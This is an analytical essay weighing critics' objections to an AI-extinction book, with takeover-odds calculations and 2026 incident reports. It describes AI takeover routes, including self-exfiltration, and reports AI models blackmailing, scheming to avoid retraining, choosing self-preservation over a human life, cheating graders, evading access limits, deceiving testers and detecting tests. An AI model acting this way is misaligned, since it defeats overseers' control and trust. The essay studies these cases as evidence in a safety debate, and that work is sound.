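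Marcus would have a better objection if he dropped the point about malice. Today's models usually follow instructions and refuse to help with serious crimes, and one could argue that this is evidence about how their successors will behave. A reviewer who writes as Nostream argued along these lines and put the risk at 10 to 20 percent. Zvi replied that Nostream was drawing far too many conclusions from current language models. They disagree about whether good behaviour in weak systems carries over to strong ones, which is the central question in Unaligned.

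### The multiplied odds

Marcus accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of a statistical error. He says that in their scenarios, AIs decide to build biological weapons, they blackmail everyone in their way, everyone gives in, and the authorities somehow notice nothing. He argues that each step is improbable, so the whole sequence has "really long odds".

He gives no figures. As an illustration, if a plan has five steps, and each has a 50 percent chance of success given that the earlier ones worked, the whole plan has a 0.5<sup>5</sup> chance of success, or about 3.1 percent.

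Zvi answers that blocking one step wouldn't necessarily stop the AI in the book's story, because it games out different actions, keeps backup options and expects many of its moves to fail. The story also doesn't require everybody to be oblivious. Any particular story is improbable because it must contain many distinct events. Stockfish will beat you at chess, even though the chance that it will do so with one exact sequence of thirty moves is tiny.

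If the AI has twenty routes to victory, each with an independent 3.1 percent chance of success, the chance that all twenty fail is (31/32)<sup>20</sup>, or about 53 percent. That gives the AI about a 47 percent chance of winning. With fifty such routes, its chance would be about 80 percent.

The routes probably aren't independent, which would make Marcus's objection stronger than this suggests. Every route may begin with the AI copying itself out of its company's computers without anyone noticing. If that step fails, all twenty routes fail. The table gives the AI's chance of winning for different numbers of shared steps. Each route still has five steps, each with a 50 percent chance of success, so any one route alone has a 3.1 percent chance.

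| Steps that all twenty routes share | Chance that at least one route works |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 23% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 3% |

If all the routes share one step, the AI's chance can never exceed 50 percent, however many routes it has. If they share all five steps, the twenty routes amount to one, and the chance is again Marcus's original figure.

The table also helps with a disagreement between Zvi and Nostream. Nostream thinks that accepting any one of several ways in which the world differs from the book should lower your estimate of the risk a lot. Zvi calls this something like a "conjunction fallacy fallacy", the mistake of assuming that breaking a dangerous chain at one point makes us safe. Nostream's argument works for a step that every route to disaster needs, such as the AI having goals that conflict with ours, but Zvi is right when the step belongs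 to only one story, as Sable's cancer virus does.

Failed attempts also lower the AI's odds, because they can alert people. Suppose the AI tries its twenty routes one after another, and each failure carries a 20 percent chance that somebody notices and shuts it down for good. Its chance of winning falls from 47 percent to about 14 percent, even if the routes share no steps.

A shared cause can also help the AI. Marcus multiplies the probabilities of the steps as though they were independent, but an AI's success at four steps suggests that it is capable enough to be likelier to manage the fifth. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the AI is capable and succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time, and a 50 percent chance that it is limited and succeeds at each step only 10 percent of the time. Any single step still has a 50 percent chance of success, but a five-step plan now succeeds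 about 30 percent of the time, nearly ten times as often as it would if the steps were independent. If this AI has twenty independent routes, its chance of success is almost exactly 50 percent, which is the chance that it is capable.

If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing them all could be 3 percent or 50 percent, depending on whether the failures share a cause, and neither Marcus nor Zvi has evidence about that. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence is by definition capable enough to complete such steps reliably. Marcus could answer that nobody knows whether any mind, however clever, could succeed at them nine times out of ten when accidents happen and experiments are slow.

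### Whether people could fight back

Marcus's third objection is that an AI victory in a conflict seems possible but not inevitable. He quotes the Prussian field marshal Helmuth von Moltke's saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. He argues that an AI's attack may not work and that people would then fight back.

Moltke's saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy helps Marcus less than it seems to. Moltke advised commanders to prepare for several outcomes and adapt as the battle changed, and his armies beat Austria in 1866 and France a few years later. If he was right, the defenders' plans won't survive either, and war favours whichever side adapts faster.

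People also have to recognize that they are in a war before they can fight it, and the people who help Sable look for cancer cures think they are fighting a disease.

A year after Marcus's review, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. In *Two dire warnings* (2026), Marcus found Coxon's account of how people at OpenAI and Anthropic think plausible and disconcerting, but thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI was likely to do anytime soon. The next day, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus told Cooper not to worry about Coxon's scenario. He republished parts of his review as "all still quite relevant", and complained that doomers underestimate humanity and know "not the slightest thing" about how war works.

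Marcus's argument about extinction is sharper than any in his dispute with Zvi. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and nobody could unplug them, somebody would still have to explain how this leads to the annihilation of the species. He calls the book the best attempt he has seen, but finds that part of it weak and unconvincing.

Defeat and extinction are indeed different. Some people live on remote islands, and others spend months at a time in submarines, so finding and killing everyone would be far harder than winning a war. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the AI wouldn't have to hunt anybody, because its industry would eventually make the Earth too hot to live on. This is coherent, but in this account extinction comes only after the AI has won and has had time to build on an enormous scale. A reader who thinks people might win, or might at least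 keep the AI from building so much, has a reason to doubt that everyone dies.

Zvi is "very confident" that Marcus is wrong about the war. He also doubts that people would unite and become ruthless once they knew the AI was against them. But he thinks neither question needs to be settled. If a superintelligence has a large chance of winning, as he takes Marcus to believe, "we definitely should not build it".

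The reply works only if the chance is large. According to Zvi, Marcus said that the AI's victory seems possible, but "possible" could also describe a one-in-a-thousand chance. With about eight billion people alive, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone amounts to 400 million expected deaths, and a 0.1 percent chance to 8 million. Very few governments would knowingly accept the higher risk for any technology, but some might accept the lower one for a technology that promised to cure most diseases.

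The expected deaths also leave out the people who would die in a war that humanity won. Tens of millions of people died in the Second World War, which the Allies won. If Marcus is right that humanity could beat a hostile superintelligence, the title claim becomes less likely, but the prospect of a war, even one that people might win, is still a strong reason not to build the superintelligence. His eighth point of agreement suggests he might accept this.

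### What people did in 2026

Marcus assumes that people would respond vigorously to an attack. Zvi wrote in 2025 that anyone who expected all the server farms to be shut down at the first sign of trouble was not paying enough attention to the world. The incidents of 2026 partly tested both views.

People first had to notice the attack. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates it to 11–13 July. Hugging Face announced it on 16 July, but only on 20 July did OpenAI work out that its own agents were probably responsible and move to contain them. A week is quick for an ordinary computer crime investigation, but it would be a long time to leave a hostile superintelligence unchecked.

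OpenAI then did slow down. In August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*, and began releasing Astra on 3 September. On 20 September another agent got around the limits on its internet access. This time OpenAI said it would pause all other training of its most capable models that involved tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its limits.

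These decisions support Marcus up to a point. A company with a lot of money at stake stopped some of its most valuable work twice in two months, and was stricter the second time. Others were also cautious. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk, Shapira lists Google's decision to restrict access to its new Gemini model over safety concerns. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. The Greek news site Newsit reported in *Τζέικομπ Κόξον* that the heads of rival laboratories had agreed within days of Coxon's warning.

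But nobody turned off all the server farms. OpenAI's first pause was short and covered only part of its training, and the company released its most powerful model within a week of restarting its largest run. Amodei wanted coordination because a company that stops alone can lose its place to a competitor that continues. Industry leaders had made the same argument to the US government in July. Policy experts told Mother Jones in August that Congress was unlikely to pass such legislation that session.

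The governments did not unite. President Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only safeguard the United States needed, while Newsit reports that China dismissed the American executives' fears as scaremongering. Trump said in late September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. His administration did obtain a pledge from the biggest AI companies, but only to police themselves.

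Marcus had some reason to expect this. Earlier in 2026 he quoted with approval the writer Casey Mock, who accuses doomers of assuming officials will respond sensibly to a careful argument, and of forgetting about "bad faith, impulsiveness" and petty rivalries. Mock was explaining why the doomers' campaign had gone wrong, but the same officials would have to organize the defence that Marcus is counting on.

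Still, the incidents showed how people respond to warnings, and they may respond differently to a deadly attack. Countries have often ignored clear warnings and then fought hard once attacked. Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and a president who refuses to slow an industry over a computer break-in might act differently after a massacre. Marcus could be right that people would fight ferociously, even if Zvi is right that they would do very little beforehand.

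Events beforehand matter most if a misaligned AI fails in small ways first. In the earlier calculation, a 20 percent chance that each failure would end in a permanent shutdown cut the AI's chance of winning by more than two thirds. In 2026 people noticed failures, but the shutdowns were temporary and applied to one company at a time. Such shutdowns help much less than the permanent ones in the calculation, unless the company uses the pause to find and fix what went wrong.

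Later in the year, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, also wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He thought a good outcome was possible but would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Some politicians wanted much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, responded to Wang by calling on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this couldn't wait until 2027.

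## The objection that the case has no evidence and cannot be tested

Marcus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares set the odds of disaster too high, while other critics say the book gives readers no way to check any odds. Becker wrote in The Atlantic that the authors make no "evidence-based scientific case". In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it was wrong.

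Some sympathetic readers were disappointed too. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes looking forward to a detailed explanation of how modern AI systems work and why advanced ones could be dangerous, and not finding it in the book.

Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat his calculation, but there are no records of past superintelligences from which to calculate the chance of AI doom.

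The lack of a precedent isn't enough reason to dismiss the book, because a theory that has passed tests on things that already exist can support a forecast about something new. Nobody had landed on the Moon before 1969, but engineers had good reason for some confidence because they had fired the engines on test stands and knew how gravity would bend the spacecraft's path. The more serious objection is that the book's theory hasn't passed any such tests.

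### The Mechanize essay

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this objection most fully, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are not skeptical about AI capabilities. The three founded Mechanize, a start-up that is trying to automate software engineering and hopes eventually to enable the automation of all valuable work in the economy, and they expect that AI systems will be able to resist human control in some circumstances.

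They also have a stake in the question, because a government would shut their company down if it accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. One of the three acknowledged in the comments under the essay that he stands to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky does. He added that he had been arguing against proposals to pause AI since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start a company. Readers can take this stake into account and still check the essay's argument.

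In the book's chapter on why an AI's wants would differ from ours, Barnett and colleagues find a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about the imaginary chatbot Mink, but "effectively zero empirical research". They ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems we already have, and don't demand that they produce a hostile superintelligence.

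In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply on LessWrong, S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk and says each chapter's argument fits into a sentence or two without them. This is true, but an argument that short can still lack evidence.

Other readers said the essay addresses the wrong argument. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who found the general case for doom fairly convincing but the book's version weak, wanted the three to answer the best version. In that version, a superintelligence doesn't need alien preferences to be disastrous. It only has to pursue something that fails to capture what people collectively want, which nobody can define.

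Yarrow Bouchard replied that the commenter was making a different argument, because alien preferences are central to Yudkowsky and Soares's. Critics may reasonably treat a new and carefully prepared book as its authors' best statement of their case. Bouchard also agreed that refuting the book wouldn't refute everyone in AI safety. That seems right, but someone deciding how much to worry also needs an answer to the commenter's version, which the essay covers in much less detail.

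### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

The book relies heavily on evolution to explain why training gives an AI wants that its makers didn't choose. Barnett and colleagues accept that evolution and AI training both make repeated small changes guided by some measure of success, but they think the similarity more or less ends there.

Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Engineers write a loss function, a formula that turns the model's errors on the training examples into a single number. For every weight, the procedure calculates how fast the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in whichever direction lowers the loss:

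new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the loss for that weight)

Each of the billions of weights has its own slope, so each gets its own correction.

Natural selection makes some genes more common because the organisms that carry them leave more offspring. It doesn't correct individual connections in anyone's brain. The human genome has about three billion pairs of chemical letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold about six billion bits. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Even at one bit per connection, the genome could specify fewer than one in ten thousand of them. The rest depends on general rules of growth and on what a person learns, and children don't inherit what their parents learned.

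Barnett and colleagues conclude that evolution resembles designing a learning procedure that later trains a brain, so its results were unsurprisingly hard to predict. They compare gradient descent to the learning itself, and write that "you do get what you train for." For example, a child who grows up where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

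S.K. answers that the same reasoning fails for extramarital sex, which people have gone on having despite centuries of condemnation. The example of moneylending shows that upbringing is good at shaping what people say is wrong, but it's less clear how well it shapes what they do when they want something badly. Unlike a model that starts with random weights, a child is also born with instincts that make her care what her neighbours think.

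Another commenter on the Forum criticized the comparison with the genome. Gradient descent adjusts every weight precisely, but engineers don't decide what any particular weight should be. The procedure follows a simple loss function and a standard rule, both of which would easily fit into a strand of DNA. In the commenter's description, engineers "define some loss functions on vibes and see what works". This description leaves out the training data, which engineers choose and which can contain far more information than a genome.

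A toy example shows that when two traits always occur together in the training data, the weights a model learns can depend on where they start. Suppose a model scores answers by adding one weight if the answer helps the user and another if it pleases the user. In training, every answer either does both and should score 1, or does neither and should score 0. Any two weights that add up to 1 fit this data perfectly. If both weights start at 0, gradient descent raises them equally and stops at 0.5 and 0.5. If the weight for helping starts at 0 and the weight for pleasing starts at 0.8, it stops at 0.1 and 0.9.

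The second model gives nine times as much weight to pleasing people as to helping them. More training on the same examples won't change that, because the loss is already zero. The engineers need examples of answers that do only one of the two, such as a flattering answer that does harm and an unwelcome one that helps. If they set the target score to 0 for the first and 1 for the second, only weights of 1 for helping and 0 for pleasing will fit.

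Being able to adjust every weight is therefore less important than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Engineers' ability to choose the examples matters more, provided they think of the right ones.

### Harms on the evolution analogy

Bentham's Bulldog, a philosophy blogger who reviewed the book, thinks the training that companies would do anyway has about a 70 percent chance of preventing catastrophic misalignment. He listed five ways in which evolution differs from reinforcement learning. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, discussed these differences in a reply to him.

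Harms first points out that the book's online supplement makes the underlying argument without relying on evolution. An AI that learns to paint a barn red may not care about red barns. It might instead like smooth movements of its arm, bright colours or approving looks, any of which could lead it to paint the barn during training.

Bentham's Bulldog's best point is that engineers deliberately aim for good behaviour in situations beyond the training examples, while evolution did nothing to prepare us for birth control. Harms agrees that this is important and sees some hope in it. But he doesn't see the companies doing it, and doubts they could foresee technologies nobody has invented. He imagines a human mind copied onto a computer that has edited itself to want only to get rich as an accountant. A language model's training teaches it almost nothing about how to treat such a being, just as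 our ancestors had almost no experience with condoms.

Evolution got people to have children partly by making them like sex, and Bentham's Bulldog asks what the equivalent would be in an AI that is "just directly being optimized for some aim". Harms suggests that the AI might come to like being polite, refusing to print copyrighted lyrics, ending replies with a question, or telling people what they want to hear. All of these went along with good conduct in training, but none would make a good ultimate goal.

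He also describes how indirect the training is. In a common version of reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first train a model to imitate ideal answers. Paid workers then choose the better of two answers from that model, over many such pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and scores new answers, and the engineers train the main model to score well. Because the main model often learns to get high scores for bad answers, they usually add a penalty for straying too far from the version trained to imitate. At most, the procedure selects for answers the reward model predicts workers would prefer, and workers can prefer a wrong answer.

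Bentham's Bulldog also argued that evolution selected organisms for being fit, not for believing that fitness was what mattered. Harms replies that reinforcement learning likewise rewards what a model does, not what it believes. In conversation, Bentham's Bulldog explained that he was thinking of people who check the results, as animal breeders do. He had also written that training follows a plan and evolution doesn't. Harms thinks this confuses the procedure with the people running it, but he accepts that having planners helps.

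The last difference is that trained AIs rarely make mistakes in their training environments, while animals often fail to maximize their number of offspring. Harms calls the comparison unfair because animals live in a much messier world. He adds that a high score in training may not be what we want.

Nearly everything Harms concedes supports Kraus's point that evolution had no engineers to step in and run tests. The evolution analogy is therefore good evidence that rewarding behaviour doesn't determine motives, but it is a poor guide to how far motives will stray when intelligent people are trying to correct them. It can't by itself justify the book's phrase "vanishingly unlikely".

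### What present models show

The evidence that Barnett and colleagues could find was mostly in the online supplement, which lists six sets of incidents:

- Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed and wrote computer worms in tests.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had invented.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on programming tasks.
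- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theory of "alien drives" predicts exactly this behaviour. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is recognizably human, since Hitler was a human antisemite and people also cheat, flatter and blackmail. They add that such behaviour is rare. They also note that Yudkowsky and Soares favour making people more intelligent, and argue that if superintelligent humans would be acceptable, AIs with similar morals should be too.

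In one of S.K.'s stranger cases, OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post messages about it on Reddit. Some Claude models showed a similar fixation, which nobody has properly explained. S.K. also says that xAI didn't intend Grok to call itself MechaHitler. An employee had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, an instruction that would lead few people to call themselves Hitler.

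But whether we call these drives human or alien matters less than either side suggests. S.K. points out that if AIs had human drives, aligning them might be no easier than it would have been to keep Germans from supporting the Nazis. People with ordinary human motives have been murderous dictators, and they depended on others to carry out their orders. An AI with the same motives, greater abilities and less need for help would also be dangerous.

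Everyday use gives Barnett and colleagues better evidence. Millions of people talk to AI systems every day about things that never came up in training, and companies keep giving the systems new tools, yet people rarely, if ever, catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares discount this because companies trained the models until they sounded friendly, and many different goals could make a model act friendly.

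Barnett and colleagues answer that you could say the same about a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or planning to poison everyone, but they say suspecting a plot without specific evidence would be silly.

The comparison works because we know that colleagues have had countless chances to poison the cookies and that almost none have done so. No AI has yet had a real chance to take over the world, so good behaviour so far is weak evidence of what an AI would do with that chance. Still, the possibility that a model is hiding something isn't evidence that it is, so suspicion needs some positive reason.

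Harms expects little open plotting at this stage because training can reward or punish only what a model does, and he doubts that companies put many takeover attempts into their training exercises. Planning a takeover would usually bring a model no reward there, so training would not encourage it. He also thinks that current models are too focused on their immediate task to come up with the idea. He believes that no existing AI is aligned, and that most look friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm.

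### Why critics call the theory unfalsifiable

If the theory predicts good behaviour from AI models, and bad behaviour also supports it, nothing seems to count as evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues say that Yudkowsky and Soares did not expect today's language models, or how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way. When this happened, Yudkowsky and Soares said their theory had always allowed for it. Barnett and colleagues call this method closer to theology than to science.

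Suppose a reader gives equal odds to the book's theory and to a rival theory that training works well, and then learns that chatbots behave well nearly all the time. If the rival theory made this 95 percent likely and the book's theory made it 90 percent likely, her confidence in the book's theory should fall only from 50 percent to about 49 percent. If the book's theory instead made it only 30 percent likely, her confidence should fall to 24 percent.

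The weight of this evidence therefore depends on how strongly the theory predicted good behaviour from weak systems. Someone who chooses the 90 percent figure after seeing how the chatbots behave can protect the theory from almost any evidence. This is a weakness in how Yudkowsky and Soares present their case, and it should make readers slower to accept their near-certainty, but it doesn't make the theory false. One Forum commenter argued that a risk can follow logically from what a future system would be able to do, even if nobody can observe the risk in a system that lacks the ability. That is reasonable, but the premises of such an argument still need support.

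MIRI's supporters sometimes say that it did predict how modern systems would fail. Another commenter traced the idea back to much older research. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for riding towards a target but not penalized for riding away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on each lap. In a 2004 experiment, a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track shuttled back and forth along one straight stretch. These examples weaken MIRI's claim to special foresight. They also show that machines have for decades found unintended ways to earn rewards, which supports the book's premise about training.

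Barnett and colleagues' own view is easier to test, since they would presumably have to abandon it if companies began catching AIs plotting to kill people. But their confidence about superintelligence rests on the prediction that the methods that improved chatbots will keep working, and nobody has tested that either.

They defend it by challenging the book's claim that we get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between the time before an AI could kill everyone, when engineers can test their ideas, and the time after, when those ideas must already work. Barnett and colleagues ask why there should be a sharp line between the two. They give the example of Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar position, able to resist people sometimes but not always, while engineers find and fix problems. Similarly,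 they argue, if we made people smarter by genetic engineering over several generations, we would get many chances to correct mistakes before the enhanced people could defeat the rest of us.

The book's supplement answers with an analogy about people trying to enslave young dragons. How fast the dragons grew wouldn't much matter, because one day they would be big enough to roast their owners. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them safer.

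Barnett and colleagues are right that gradual progress gives people more chances to learn, but they need to show that the lessons carry over to AIs that could rebel successfully. Engineers can test a bridge with heavier and heavier lorries because steel behaves the same whether or not anyone is inspecting it. S.K. says that today's best models can probably detect when someone is testing them, and that an AI might not rebel until it thought it could succeed. If so, years of good results would be little evidence of how an AI would behave once it could succeed.

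### What would count as evidence

Some parts of the case are easier to test than an AI's motives. Scripps News asked how an AI could go from hacking computers to spreading a deadly virus. Soares suggested it might create new life forms in an automated laboratory. Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, compared the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. Researchers can measure how much AI helps with the separate steps of such work without letting anyone make a dangerous virus.

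Barnett and colleagues think the trend in AI motives is already encouraging. They say that OpenAI's models became dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released each model, saw what went wrong and corrected it. But GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction, so much of that improvement is a gain in ability. A better test would compare models that all understand what people want, and see whether the more capable ones are more or less likely to do something else.

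Harms expects to see AIs gather resources and avoid shutdown in small ways before any of them thinks about taking over. He cites a research program from the company Sakana that altered its own settings to get more time, and a Claude model that schemed to avoid retraining. He predicts that when AIs start to think about expanding their power, they will sound benevolent, as if they only wanted to help more people. Somebody could check this prediction, though the benevolent wording would make it hard to tell a dangerous ambition from a sincere wish to help.

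The most useful evidence would come from reading a model's goals directly from its weights, but researchers are a long way from being able to do that. Harms cites a prediction market that put the chance at 21 percent that anyone would fully interpret GPT-2, a small model from 2019, by 2028.

### The evidence from 2026

Most of the worrying evidence from 2026 comes from OpenAI. Its account of the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it decided not to release in October, describes deception and actions that exceeded the model's authority. A model this capable can presumably understand an instruction to stay within limits, so a misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the failure. This fits the book's claim that an AI can know what people want without wanting it too.

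The same pattern appeared when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to trick a test's grader. Mother Jones reports that some of the test's security problems were impossible to solve and some agents "sacrificed" themselves for the group's aims. METR counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to work separately (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

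This looks like the bicycle experiment with far more capable machines. The agents were rewarded for satisfying a grader, and they directed their efforts at the grader. But nobody has shown that they wanted anything that would lead them to seek power after the test. Barnett and colleagues could also say that people cheat on impossible exams. They could add that OpenAI caught the problems in GPT-6.1 Astra before the public used it, which is how Barnett and colleagues expect safety to improve.

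Anthropic's results are more reassuring. The company rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September, as "low". In August it published a study in which AI systems that carried out research themselves mitigated all ten of the failures they targeted. If AI systems can do useful safety work before they become dangerous, engineers may be able to keep up with rapid progress. Harms has argued that people couldn't trust such work without some way of verifying it. The success on ten known failures is some evidence that people can trust it, at least when they know what they are looking for.

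A low rating for Opus 5.5 could mean that the model has no harmful aims, or that it has little ability to act on them, and only the first would be evidence against Unaligned. Anthropic also rated its own product. People had already identified the ten failures in its study, whereas the book's main concern is a failure that nobody notices until the AI is too powerful to correct. Mitigating a failure also means making it rarer or less severe, which may not be enough if a single occurrence is fatal.

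None of the four cases involved a system that could have defeated humanity, so they don't show what an AI with that ability would do. They still bear on the theory, because OpenAI's tests are evidence against the view that good behaviour comes automatically with greater ability, and Anthropic's study is evidence against the view that engineers can't correct the failures they find.

People inside the field don't treat the reassuring results as conclusive. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, put the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at about 50 percent. He doesn't expect to move that figure below 10 percent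 or above 90 percent before the outcome is known. If he is right, governments won't have the kind of evidence Barnett and colleagues are asking for when they have to decide whether to allow superintelligence.

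## The objection that warnings of doom serve the industry and hide present harms

Some critics discount warnings from people at AI companies because they think the companies profit from fear. A firm that says its product might kill everyone is also saying that it is powerful. Hype critics add that the fear draws attention away from harm AI already does. Reviewers often make these two complaints together, but either could be true without the other. For example, the warnings could crowd out news about data centres even if they sold no software.

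### Fear as advertising

The headline on Adam Becker's review in The Atlantic called AI doomsayers "useful idiots," meaning people who serve a cause without realizing it. The phrase fits Becker's view that Yudkowsky and Soares are earnest but wrong, and that they help the industry by accident.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna have developed the charge furthest. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* quotes a 2023 thread in which Bender wrote that "AI doomerism is also #AIhype", because software that could take over the world "must be something amazing". The cover copy of their book, *The AI Con*, says that AI is not going to take over the world and calls such fears symptoms of corporate hype. *Beyond the Hype*, their summary of the book, says that the technology rests on "a parlor trick" and that chatbots can't do everything they supposedly do. In an interview with the San Francisco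 broadcaster KQED, they described AI's boosters and doomers as flip sides of the same coin.

Their thesis combines a claim about machines with a claim that warnings about them are advertising. If chatbots are a trick and their successors will be too, superintelligence isn't coming and anyone who warns of it is exaggerating. That denies the premise that superintelligence is reachable, which we can test by measuring what the models can do. Even if the warnings are advertising, that doesn't make superintelligence any less likely. Nobody can know that a warning exaggerates, and so is hype, without knowing how dangerous the machines are.

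In *"The AI Con" Con*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacks the claim about machines. He says that Bender and Hanna describe AI roughly as it was in 2020, and that they admit they don't use the technology. Not using chatbots makes it harder for a linguist to judge how fast they are improving, though she can still be right about how they work.

Stephen Marche reviewed *The AI Con* and "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" together in The New York Times. The blog Simanaitis Says (2025) quotes his complaints about the second book's "weird, unhelpful parables", its extra notes behind QR codes, and its tangents, which made him feel locked in a room with annoying students trying mushrooms. The blogger loved these complaints and decided to skip the book. Marche may well be right about the parables, but a reader who skips the book because of them still doesn't know whether its argument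 works.

### When warnings are profitable

The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* argues that awe at AI's power brings in funding, and remarks that weapons manufacturers and cult leaders have profited from predictions of apocalypse before. But the cult leader's prophecy is false, while the weapons really do kill people, so we can't tell whether a warning is true from the fact that somebody profits from it.

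Whether people benefit from warning of doom affects how much to trust them when they do. Suppose a reader puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and then hears an AI company's employee warn about it. If warnings are good for business, employees might give them 30 percent of the time when the danger is real and 25 percent of the time when it isn't. The reader should then raise the estimate only to about 23 percent. If employees gain nothing by speaking out, they might do it 20 percent of the time when the danger is real and 5 percent of the time when it isn't, and the reader should raise the estimate to 50 percent.

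Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic looks more like the second case. The Nation notes that nobody has clearly explained how an employee who attacks a company on his way out could be doing its marketing. Prospect's partial answer is that the industry has spread the myth of its own genius so successfully that its members now seem to believe it. Coxon could be sincere and still have picked up his fears from colleagues who had commercial reasons to encourage them.

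The claim that these warnings are marketing is less convincing for Yudkowsky, who was making his case long before companies had chatbots to sell. His defenders also point out that the book calls for governments to ban the industry's main project, which is hard to explain as promotion. These are good answers to anyone who thinks he is insincere. But Becker already grants that he is sincere, and people can help an industry unintentionally even while demanding that it be shut down.

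This version of the charge has some historical support. In his New Statesman review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) names Yudkowsky as one of the people who gave the AI industry its intellectual foundations, but adds that Yudkowsky has since changed his mind. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (2025) argues that the doomers inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that superintelligence was achievable and would be supremely powerful. It says they were repeating the mistake by telling Western governments the same thing.

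Marcus thinks this has now happened. He argues that doomers gave the companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. In his view, this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, reacted so aggressively when Anthropic resisted the use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous drones.

If Palladium and Marcus are right, the more convincingly Yudkowsky and Soares describe what a superintelligence could do, the more some readers will want one. That is a reason to doubt that another loud warning will bring about the ban, but not to think superintelligence would be safe. If the warnings were correct, a founder who read them and started a laboratory has made the danger more urgent.

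### Warnings and revenue

The claim that fear brings in money is partly testable. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say there is no evidence that talk of existential risk has caused investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the worry. Uuk isn't neutral, since he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Still, the explanation fits the dates, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, though fear could also have made a smaller contribution.

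In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed calls to pace the development of AI while their businesses were booming. Reuters had reported a month earlier that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The Nation expected Anthropic to go public in October at a value of about $2 trillion, and OpenAI to follow in 2027 at $1 trillion.

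The Nation concludes that AI executives' dark predictions don't seem to have hurt them with investors, and may not have helped either. A firm that pays for an AI system to write code mostly cares whether the code works, and the systems had improved a great deal.

The Nation cites a Pew poll in which the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in 2026. If warnings of doom are advertising, they have not won over the public, although they might still impress investors.

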